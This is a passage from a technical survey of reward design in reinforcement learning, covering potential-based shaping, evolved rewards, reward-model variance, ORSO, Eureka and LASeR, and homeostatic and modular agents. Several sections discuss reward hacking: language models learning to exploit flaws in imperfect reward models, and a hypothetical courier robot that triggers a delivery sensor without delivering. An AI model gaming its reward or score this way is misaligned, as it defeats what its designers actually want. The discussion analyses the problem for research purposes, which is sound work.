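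Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general solution in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), which for the courier might be minus its distance from the address. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ignoring discounting, the courier earns 1 for each block towards the address and loses 1 for each block away from it, so a full circle is worth nothing. With discounting, the extra rewards over an endless run (with bounded potentials) add up to

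$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward must have this form if it is to leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the environment.

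Eric Wiewiora later showed that, for agents such as Q-learners, potential-based shaping has the same effect on behaviour as raising the agent's initial value estimates by Φ(s) in each state. As the agent learns, experience gradually replaces those initial estimates, and the effect of the shaping disappears.

Singh and colleagues argue that this makes shaping unsuitable for many limited agents. In the boxes experiment with food only in the second half, the agent has to keep opening boxes for 10,000 steps without any food, and a temporary incentive might wear off before the food appears. In the worm experiment, the best policy according to the agent's faulty model is to stay stuck, and shaping would not change this because it preserves the best policy.

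Potential-based shaping has a lasting effect on an agent that plans only H steps ahead. The extra rewards along its plan add up to γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), so the agent in effect adds a score for the state where its plan ends, much as chess programs score the positions at the end of their search. Sorg compared this kind of scoring with a free choice of reward, in several kinds of planner and in games including Othello, and found that the free choice did better. A designer who uses only potential-based rewards may therefore rule out the best reward for her agent.

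### Learning the reward instead of trying them all

The boxes search needed many simulated lifetimes for each of 54,000 rewards, and the number of possible rewards multiplies with every feature they can depend on. Researchers have therefore looked for faster methods, some inspired by evolution and others based on gradients.

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming to find rewards for an agent in the hungry-and-thirsty game. The method repeatedly alters and recombines small programs, each of which computes a reward, and keeps the most successful ones. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved rewards did better than the best reward from the exhaustive search, because the exhaustive search had tried only a fixed grid of values and evolution could choose values in between. Adding the agent's position as an input improved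 the rewards slightly, and adding two or four irrelevant random numbers slowed the evolutionary search only a little. These results come from one small game, and Niekum describes them as early.

Niekum's method still needs a fitness function to rank the programs. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) does not use one. Its agents move around a simulated space, gain energy by eating, and lose it by moving and by being alive. An agent with little energy is more likely to die, and one with plenty is more likely to have a child, which inherits the parent's reward function with random changes. The reward is a weighted sum of the food eaten and the force of the agent's movements. Each agent learns from its reward during its lifetime, and a reward function spreads if the agents that have it leave more descendants than others.

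The weight on food evolved to be positive, as Kanagawa and Doya expected. They also expected movement to become slightly unpleasant, since it uses energy. In some populations it did, but in others agents evolved a large positive reward for moving, which made them overactive and inefficient at finding food. When food was scarcer, or the researchers moved it periodically, the reward for movement was smaller. When food was too plentiful, rewards stopped evolving. A reward shaped by survival can therefore include wasteful preferences if they don't greatly reduce the agents' number of descendants.

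Gradient methods adjust the reward while the agent learns. Let η stand for the parameters of the reward function and θ for those of the policy. The agent takes a step that increases its return under the current reward, J_η:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$$

The designer's algorithm then works out how a small change to η would have changed θ′, and how that would have changed the return by the designer's own standard, J_F:

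$$\nabla_\eta J_F(\theta') = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'} J_F(\theta')$$

If a slightly larger reward for opening boxes would have led to more eating, the algorithm increases that reward. Sorg developed an earlier gradient method for agents that plan. It improves the reward during a single lifetime, and the computation it needs at each step is proportional to the agent's own. In his experiments, it produced better agents than the designer's own reward.

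A method that measures a reward's effect only one update ahead can miss rewards whose benefits come much later. In the boxes world with no food in the first half, no change to the reward affects eating for 10,000 steps, so the gradient is zero throughout that period. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zeyu Zheng and colleagues instead trained a reward function over many lifetimes to increase an agent's return over a whole lifetime.

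### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

If the best reward depends on the agent, a reward that works well for one algorithm may work badly for another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. They tested for it in a 200-step version of the hungry-and-thirsty game, using 5,196 reward functions that each assign one value to every combination of hunger and thirst. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward under each of several settings and counted the steps on which the agents were not hungry.

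They then ranked the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. It was 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. Knowing which rewards worked best under one setting would therefore have been almost no help to a designer in predicting which worked best under another.

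Part of this may be noise, because averages over ten agents are imprecise and random errors make rankings look less alike. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal under a given reward, so those comparisons reflect more than how fast agents learn. But noise cannot explain the most extreme cases, which Booth and colleagues repeated 1,000 times. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents using it scored between about 87,000 and 102,000 (a 90% interval) with a discount factor of 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99.

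They also compared Q-learning with PPO and two other deep-learning algorithms, DDQN and A2C. Because the deep-learning algorithms take longer to train, they used only 107 rewards, all written by participants in their study of experts. The rankings for PPO and A2C were somewhat similar, with a tau of 0.25, and the best reward for both gave 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. PPO and Q-learning had a tau of 0.13, and the other four pairs were between −0.08 and −0.01. One reward scored about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, which had learned almost nothing.

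In the study of experts, each person tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one of the 30 experts added rewards for subgoals or similar guidance, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward for not being hungry. To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least when food and water were close together. They tested all of these people's rewards with DDQN, PPO and A2C. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a reward that, with at least one of these algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

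The figure of 68% overstates how often the experts made a mistake. They chose their own algorithm and settings and were competing for a bonus, so they had good reason to pick the reward that worked best with those choices. The test ignored those choices and counted a reward as overfitted if a discarded reward beat it on any of the three standard algorithms. This shows that the submitted rewards often did not carry over to other algorithms, but not that they were bad choices for the experts' own agents.

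Singh and colleagues set out to find rewards tailored to a particular learner, which is close to what Booth and colleagues call overfitting. The tailoring causes trouble when someone uses the reward for another purpose. If researchers tune a reward for their own algorithm and then use it to compare that algorithm with a rival's, the rival's is at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one as a setting of the learning algorithm. They also point out that automated methods usually fix the reward before tuning the rest of the agent, though it may be better to search for both together.

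### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Language-model developers face the same problem when they choose a reward model. They usually compare reward models by accuracy, which is the share of pairs of outputs that a model ranks in the same order as people do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a language model very slowly. What it may lack is reward variance, a measure of how far apart it places the outputs that the language model is likely to write:

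$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose that a language model can give three answers to a prompt. It writes y₁ and y₂ with probability 0.495 each and y₃ with probability 0.01. People like y₃ best, then y₁, then y₂. Two reward models score the answers as follows:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
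|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| First reward model | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0098 |
| Second reward model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The first model ranks every pair correctly, but it gives almost the same score to the two answers that the language model usually writes. Its only large score difference involves an answer that appears once in a hundred attempts. The second model wrongly scores y₁ above y₃ but clearly separates y₁ from y₂.

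Suppose that the true values of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.5, 0 and 1, and that the policy has one adjustable parameter for each answer. The gradient then changes each parameter at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. At the start of training, the average true value rises about 85 times as fast with the second reward model as with the first. But training with the second model eventually makes the policy write y₁ every time, for a true value of 0.5, whereas training with the first would eventually make it write y₃, for a true value of 1. Which reward model is better therefore depends on how long the developer can train the policy.

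A reward model can have both high accuracy and high variance. For example, a third model with scores of 0.9, 0 and 1 would rank every pair correctly and have a variance of about 0.20.

Razin and colleagues prove that with low variance, training is slow by any measure of progress. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. The time that it takes to raise the expected value of any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount is at least of order

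$$V^{-1/3}$$

so making the variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, which was already known. The new part of the proof shows that the gradient also cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small as well. The bound is only a minimum, and high variance does not guarantee fast progress.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, yet training with it takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. For the same policy, there is also a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, yet training with it achieves the same increase quickly. Training with the second model is fast because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others, however badly it ranks the rest. The theorem assumes a separate parameter for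 every possible output, which real language models do not have.

In their experiments, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a high-quality reward model called ArmoRM in place of human judgement as the true reward. They trained five reward models of their own on different mixtures of data. Some of the data compared answers that Pythia had written, and the rest compared answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale:

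| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

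The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. More surprisingly, one of the imperfect reward models did better than ArmoRM itself for the first couple of passes through the data, even though the researchers used ArmoRM to judge the results. With longer training, the advantage of imperfect models shrank, and the true reward could start to fall as the language model learned to exploit their mistakes.

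After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over the two kinds of answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a few reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but produce slow progress, and they warn that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with progress. It also matters which answers developers use to measure accuracy, because reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on Pythia's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to encourage reward hacking.

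Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for language models trained with GRPO, although their theorems do not cover GRPO's division of each group's rewards by their standard deviation. This division might be expected to solve the problem. In the example with three answers, most groups of eight would contain only y₁ and y₂, and the division would turn the tiny gap between their scores into a full-sized advantage. Accuracy matters more if a developer does not train on the scores but has the language model write several answers and picks the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that.

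Razin and colleagues also suggest that using several reward models together may do more than make reward hacking harder. If one model gives the likely answers nearly the same reward, another may separate them, so training is less likely to stall.

No reward model is best for training every language model, because reward variance depends on what the language model tends to write. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with each of four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between language models and was not always the most accurate. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in true reward. A language model's typical outputs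 also change during training, so a reward model that separates them well at the start may not do so later.

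## Selecting a reward from a set of candidates during training

A designer who cannot predict which reward will suit her agent can write several, train an agent on each and keep the agent that does best by her own score. Each candidate needs a full training run, so if she has 16 candidates and enough computing time for five runs, she will leave 11 untried.

Stopping every training run early takes less compute but can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose one candidate reward function rewards the courier for each block travelled towards the address, and another rewards it only for deliveries. The courier trained on the first soon learns to head the right way and leads for the first few hours. It then gets stuck wherever a river blocks the direct route, while the courier trained on the second slowly learns to use the bridge.

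### How ORSO divides a training budget

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat the choice as a problem of exploration and exploitation. Time spent on a weak candidate is wasted, but the designer can't tell which candidates are weak without spending some time on them. Their method, Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization, works as follows:

1. Generate K candidate rewards. In the experiments, the language model GPT-4 wrote them as short programs, and ORSO discarded any that crashed or returned infinite or undefined values when a random policy ran.
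2. Start a separate policy for each candidate.
3. Pick one candidate and train its policy on that candidate's reward for a hundredth of a full run.
4. Score the policy on the task reward, which states what the designer wants but may be hard to learn from.
5. Update the candidate's record and return to step 3.
6. When the budget runs out, return the policy with the highest task reward, along with the reward that trained it.

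The first set of candidates may contain no good reward, so ORSO replaces the whole set once one candidate has received a full run's worth of training, or once all of them lag too far behind the previous best policy. GPT-4 writes half of the new set as variations on the best reward so far and half from scratch, so that the search doesn't depend entirely on the best early reward.

Each policy trains on a single reward throughout, and the task reward never changes. ORSO is therefore a more efficient search for an optimal reward in Singh and colleagues' sense, with the task reward as the fitness function.

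### Rules for choosing what to train next

The simplest rule that Zhang and colleagues tried is epsilon-greedy. With probability 0.9 it picks the candidate with the best average score so far, and otherwise it picks at random. This works well if early scores predict later ones.

Exp3 explores more. It gives each candidate a weight w, and picks candidate i with probability

$$p_i = (1-\eta)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\eta}{K}$$

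After candidate i earns a score r, Exp3 multiplies its weight by exp(ηr/(p_iK)). Dividing by p_i, the probability of choosing candidate i, compensates for some candidates being chosen less often. With η = 0.1 and K = 8 candidates, each candidate has at least a 1.25% chance of being chosen next.

The third rule, regret balancing, tries to keep the accumulated regret of all candidates about equal. The version in ORSO, called D³RB, gives each candidate a coefficient d_i, which estimates how fast its regret builds up, and trains the candidate with the smallest value of

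$$\phi_i = d_i\sqrt{n_i}$$

where n_i is the number of turns it has had. All coefficients start out equal, so the turns do too. After each turn, D³RB checks whether the candidate's average score, plus the regret that its coefficient allows and a margin for chance, still falls short of a cautious estimate of the best average. If so, it doubles the coefficient. Because the rule keeps the values of φ close together, a candidate whose coefficient is twice as large gets about a quarter as many turns. It never drops out completely.

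### When the best candidate starts slowly

Zhang and colleagues prove that D³RB does about as well as training on the best candidate alone, provided that candidate's average score never falls and its total score is at least as high as every other candidate's after any equal number of turns. The best candidate can therefore start slowly only if no other candidate starts better. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where one reward leads at first and another overtakes it, which is when early results are misleading.

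Without that assumption, a weaker guarantee still holds. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, give it for M candidates and T turns:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\!\left(d_* M\sqrt{T} + d_*^2\sqrt{MT}\right)$$

d\* is the lowest of the candidates' peak regret coefficients, where a candidate's peak is its highest coefficient at any point in the run. A good candidate that starts badly has a high peak, and if this makes d\* four times larger, the second term of the guarantee becomes 16 times larger. The first term grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so the guarantee is weak for large sets.

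Ordinary bandit algorithms have more trouble with crossovers because they usually assume that each option's average payoff is fixed. Afshar and Pacchiano tested this with five agents that differed in learning rate, not reward. UCB, a bandit rule that adds a bonus to the score of options it has seldom tried, led early in training but then levelled off because it had settled on a learning rate that was best only at the start. D³RB ended higher, though each curve averages only three runs. D³RB can also spread its turns rather evenly. When it chose among three neural networks for Atari games, the best network got 58% of the turns in Pong but only 41% in Ms Pac-Man, where the next one got 40%.

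### ORSO on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six tasks in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator: balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a ball on a table, running with a four-legged "ant" and with a humanoid, and turning an object with two kinds of robot hand. They compared it with training on the task reward alone, with rewards written by human experts, and with naive selection, which trains on each candidate to the end. They used budgets of 5, 10 and 15 times the length of a full run, and sets of 4, 8 or 16 candidates. They repeated each combination three times, for 27 runs per task.

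ORSO matched or beat the human rewards on average, and surpassed them with a budget of ten runs or more. At the largest budget, its task reward was 56% higher than that of naive selection. The eightfold saving in the abstract comes from a different comparison, in which ORSO on one GPU matched the performance of the human rewards in about the same time as naive selection running on up to eight GPUs in parallel. These times are estimates based on the length of one training iteration.

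D³RB did best on average, closely followed by Exp3. Even epsilon-greedy did much better than naive selection, so most of the gain comes from not giving every candidate a full run.

A harder test on the ant task used 96 candidate rewards and a budget of 15 runs, or about 16% of a run per candidate if divided equally. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents fully on all 96 rewards to find out which were best. With D³RB, ORSO's picks included the rewards ranked first, fifth and eighth, which scored between 9.6 and 10.2, while many other candidates scored below 5.

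All the agents used training settings that other researchers had tuned for the human rewards, which makes it more impressive that ORSO matched the performance of those rewards. But Booth and colleagues found that rankings of rewards change greatly with an agent's settings, so the selected candidates may not work well for an agent with different settings.

### Language models that write the candidates

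ORSO took the idea of generating rewards with GPT-4 from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the environment's source code, with the existing reward removed, and asks for 16 reward programs. It trains a policy on each program and measures the policy's fitness, a score supplied with the task. GPT-4 then receives the best program and a report of how the fitness and each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. The fitness score alone would give little indication of which part to change. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches per task, so it generates 400 rewards.

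According to the abstract, the resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in another. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the abstract's figure appears to include ties.

Later researchers have mostly changed how the search works. REvolve evolves rewards in several separate populations and uses human feedback. RF-Agent treats reward design as a tree search, according to *R²E* (2026). R²E gives parallel copies of the language model different roles so that they don't all propose similar rewards. *EvoNav* (2026) designs rewards for robot navigation. Its language model can combine two good candidates, for example by taking a collision-avoidance term from one and a progress term from the other, and it receives several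 measures of each candidate's performance instead of one. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies REvolve's kind of search to the agent's learning rule.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that because these methods try to write one reward for a whole task, the rewards become complicated, and finding a good one takes either an extensive search or human feedback. It proposes splitting the task into short, simple subtasks and writing guidance for each.

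### Choosing among reward models

Developers of language models can choose from many existing reward models, but one that judges stories well may judge mathematics badly. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad et al., 2024) uses a bandit algorithm to choose a reward model for each batch of 16 prompts. The language model writes 30 answers to each prompt, and the chosen reward model scores them. *LASeR* uses the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, then trains the language model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

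The bandit rule, LinUCB, picks the reward model k with the highest value of

$$c^\top\hat\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}$$

Here c is a list of numbers that summarises the prompts in the batch. The first term predicts how useful reward model k will be for such prompts, and the second is a bonus that shrinks the more often LinUCB has chosen that model for similar batches. Unlike ORSO, LASeR trains a single policy, so the effects of every earlier choice remain in the language model.

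With four reward models to choose from, Llama-3-8B reached the following average accuracy on three tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| How LASeR and its rivals scored the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reward model, only training on human-written answers | 71.8% |
| Average score of all four reward models | 73.7% |
| A random reward model for each batch | 74.7% |
| The reward model ranked highest on RewardBench | 74.9% |
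| Pairs on which the four reward models agreed most | 75.4% |
| LASeR | 76.3% |

Choosing a reward model at random worked almost as well as using the top-ranked one throughout, so learning which one to use added only 1.6 points. On open-ended requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, LASeR's answers won 56% of comparisons against training with the top-ranked reward model and 73% against averaging all four. On a mathematics test, LASeR needed half the training time of averaging because it used only one reward model to score each batch.

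*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) criticises LASeR for choosing a reward model only once per batch, settling on one too early, and starting with no knowledge of the reward models' strengths. Its alternative, BayesianRouter, first learns from existing labelled comparisons which reward model tends to be right about which kind of answer. During training, it keeps a probability distribution over each reward model's usefulness, draws a random value from each distribution, and picks the reward model with the highest draw, so it sometimes tests models whose usefulness is uncertain. Wu and Lu report better results than LASeR on both instruction-following and reasoning. The criticism about choosing once per batch may matter least, since Nguyen and colleagues got similar performance from LASeR when they reduced the batch to a single prompt.

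### Selection by a flawed score

All these methods need a score to select rewards by. Zhang and colleagues call ORSO's reliance on a predefined task reward a key limitation. They give the example of making a four-legged robot walk with a "nice" gait, since nobody has a formula for how nice a gait is.

The rewards ORSO selected show how much such a score can leave out. For the humanoid, the task reward measures only progress towards a target. The human experts' reward also had terms for staying upright, facing the target and saving effort. The selected reward has none of these terms. It is exp(10v) − 1, where v is the speed towards the target, so going 0.1 faster multiplies the exponential term by nearly three. If a designer had also cared about posture, the selection process would not have checked for it.

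The selected reward for the ant contains a mistake. A comment in the code describes one term as a penalty for turning away from the intended direction, but the term deducts a full point when the angle is exactly right and almost nothing when it is far off. The mistake probably did little harm, because other terms are much larger. It went uncorrected because ORSO evaluates a reward only by the task score of the policy it produces.

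Errors in the score also make the winner look better than it is. Some errors are due to chance, such as a lucky training run. If true quality and chance errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_V² and σ_ε², the expected true lead of the winner over an average candidate is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\times\text{its measured lead}$$

If the variances are equal, half of the winner's lead is luck. Selection still helps, but less than it seems to. The designer can get an unbiased estimate by training and testing again, as Ma and colleagues do with five new training runs on each final reward.

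Repeating the test does not help if the score itself has a flaw. Suppose the courier's designer counts deliveries with a doorstep sensor, and one candidate reward in 100 happens to produce a courier that sets off the sensor repeatedly without delivering anything. That courier gets the highest score every time. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of them exploits the sensor, and therefore wins, is 1 − 0.99^K:

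| Number of candidates | Chance that the winner exploits the sensor |
|---|---|
| 16, as in one round of Eureka | 15% |
| 96, as in ORSO's largest test | 62% |
| 400, as in Eureka's whole search | 98% |

A larger search is therefore more likely to end with a useless courier. The problem can be worse in Eureka because its candidates are not independent. Once a reward that produces a useless courier wins a round, GPT-4 bases the next 16 candidates on it.

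Selecting rewards by a flawed score is still usually safer than training on that score. An agent trained on the sensor count would get more reward as it came closer to exploiting the sensor. In ORSO, the policy trains on the candidate rewards instead, so a flaw in the score matters only if one of those rewards happens to lead the policy to exploit it. This protection is weaker when a language model receives the scores and rewrites the rewards to raise them.

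LASeR judges a reward model by the language model's training loss rather than by a task score. The loss is low when the language model can easily learn to prefer the answers that the reward model chose. A reward model that ranks answers at random gives the language model nothing consistent to learn, so LASeR should avoid it, and Nguyen and colleagues report that the method is robust to noisy reward models. But a reward model that always prefers longer answers is also easy to learn from. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss suggests a sensible ranking because the language model can already tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. In their own check, however, it had only a slight tendency to give good answers a higher probability. They acknowledge that results may suffer if all the available reward models are weak or biased.

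BayesianRouter's labelled comparisons provide better evidence because they test whether a reward model agrees with known preferences. But they come from an existing dataset, and the language model's answers may increasingly differ from those in the dataset as training continues.

For tasks where no formula measures success, Zhang and colleagues suggest selecting with a vision-language model or a reward model trained on human preferences. That would let ORSO work on gaits, but each additional candidate would be another chance for a bad reward to win because of an error in the learned score. A designer can reduce this risk by using a second, independent test only on the finalists. If she repeats the search until a winner passes, the second test becomes part of the selection, and its errors can also let a bad reward win.

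## Switching between rewards as needs or tasks change

ORSO uses one reward function to train each policy throughout. A courier robot that runs for years has to change its goals, for example when its battery runs low or its owner sends a new address. Its designer can either replace the reward function while the robot runs, or write one fixed function that takes the robot's internal state as an input, so that the same action earns different rewards at different times.

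In *A Biologically Plausible Architecture of the Striatum*, the researchers changed an agent's reward by moving its goal between opposite corners of a grid after every 150 episodes. Over sessions of 900 episodes, the agent learned separate values for the two situations, worked out which one it was in, and switched between the values as the goal moved.

Whether a reward has changed depends partly on what the state includes. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on preferences that depend on the path taken, points out that adding variables to the state can always make such preferences fixed. For the agent on the grid, the extra variable would be the goal's position. Adding it changes behaviour only if the agent observes it and learns how it tends to change. The agent can then prepare for a switch instead of planning as though its present reward will last forever.

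### Reward as the fall in a drive

The best-known fixed reward of this kind comes from biology. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state H as a list of variables, such as blood glucose and body temperature, each with a setpoint h\*. The animal's drive D measures how far the variables are from their setpoints, and its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

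$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m},\qquad r_t = D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents n and m are free parameters. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive of an animal with only two needs is hunger squared plus thirst squared. Suppose that hunger starts at 4 and thirst at 1, and that a meal or a drink lowers the corresponding need by 1:

| Meals so far | Hunger | Thirst | Reward for eating | Reward for drinking |
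|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After three meals, eating and drinking give the same reward. A fourth meal removes the hunger. A fifth would overshoot the setpoint and give a reward of −1, so only drinking now gives a positive reward, and the animal switches to it even though its reward function has not changed.

In this example, drinking earns a reward of 1 however hungry the animal is, but real needs interfere with one another. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Their formula reproduces this when n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, relieving a thirst of 1 earns 1 if the animal is not hungry, but only 0.03 if its hunger is 4.

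The reward works only if the animal discounts the future. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})] = D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

so for γ below 1, maximising the return is the same as minimising the discounted total of future drive. Without discounting, the rewards over any stretch of time add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that starved for a week and then ate its fill would do as well as one that ate every day. The formula is also very close to potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, which would pay D(H_t) − γD(H_{t+1}) and leave the animal with no reason to prefer one policy to another.

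An agent that maximises this return can act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin apply the theory to an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the injection, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent learned the same response, since warming up early reduced the total deviation over the day. An agent that acted only on its most pressing need at each moment could not have produced this response.

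The brain also has to estimate how much a mouthful will reduce a need, since digestion takes time. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it relies on taste and smell. This would explain why thirsty animals in one experiment worked for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, and why animals seek out saccharine, which has no calories. If they are right, an animal switches between rewards according to a proxy for its needs, and a misleading taste can lead it to choose food that doesn't meet them. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach to eating over long periods.

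### One learner for each need

Keramati and Gutkin combine all the needs into one number before any learning. A modular agent instead has a separate learner, or module, for each need. Each module estimates the value of every available action from its own reward, and a rule called the arbitrator then uses these estimates to choose one action.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single learner with a modular agent in a small grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Each agent saw only the nine squares around it and its own four internal variables, which started at 0.5, had setpoints of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. It learned over a single lifetime of 30,000 steps. The single learner was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of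 each action. The modular agent had four smaller deep Q-networks, with the same total of 1.09 million parameters, and took the action with the highest sum of values across them.

The researchers first varied how long the agents made random moves at the start. The single learner improved as this period grew from one step to 10,000. The length made almost no difference to the modular agent, which did as well as the best single learners, or better, when it made only 1% of its moves at random from the beginning. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that following one module's values also provides exploration for the others. When the agent follows the food module's values to one corner, for example, the water module gains experience of places that its own values would not have led the agent to.

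In a second test, with 50 agents of each kind, the researchers fixed the fourth variable at 20 halfway through, a value the agents had never experienced. The single learner lost control of the other three variables and did not clearly recover. The modular agent kept controlling them as before, even though all four of its modules received the unfamiliar value as an input.

However, the comparison changed the reward formula as well as the number of learners. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2, so each module's drive was the square of its own deviation, while the single learner's was the square root of the sum of all the deviations' fourth powers. Under the single learner's formula, one large deviation shrinks the reward for correcting any other. With the fourth variable fixed 15 units above its setpoint, bringing another from 3 units off target to 2 earns the single learner about 0.14,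 instead of the 5 it would earn if every other variable were on target. The module responsible for the corrected variable earns 5 in both cases. The smaller rewards need not change which policy is best, but the network has to learn from much smaller differences, so the single learner's difficulty may come partly from its reward formula. Training a single learner on the sum of the four modules' rewards would separate the effect of the formula from the effect of using one learner.

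*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the fuller study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports the same pattern in various environments. It also reports that modular agents coped well as the number of needs increased, and attributes this to their built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations.

### When the modules' values do not add up

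*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding the modules' values gives too high a total wherever the modules disagree. A module that learns by ordinary Q-learning estimates the reward it would receive if it controlled every later action, but the modules cannot all be in control at once.

Suppose that the courier can wait, go to its charger or go to an address, and that reaching either place earns 1 and ends the job. Going to either place has a total value of 1, because only one module gets the reward. But with γ = 0.9, each module values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes that the courier will go to that module's goal on the next step. The total for waiting is 1.8, so the courier waits, and the same calculation applies on every later step. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey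 that starves between food and water because it has no reason to prefer either. The courier, however, waits because it ranks waiting above both goals, and occasional random choices would not fix this.

Lowering the discount factor γ can remove attractors. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent has three fruits in different directions, and each step towards one is a step away from the other two. The agent bumps into a wall forever if γ is above 0.5. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent with four moves is safe from attractors when γ is at most 1/3, provided every move is reversible and no reward is negative. But when γ is 1/3, a reward five steps away keeps only 0.4% of its value. Dulberg and colleagues added up the values from Q-learning modules with γ = 0.5, which they chose because it suited the single learner. Their results are therefore weak evidence about tasks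 that require longer plans.

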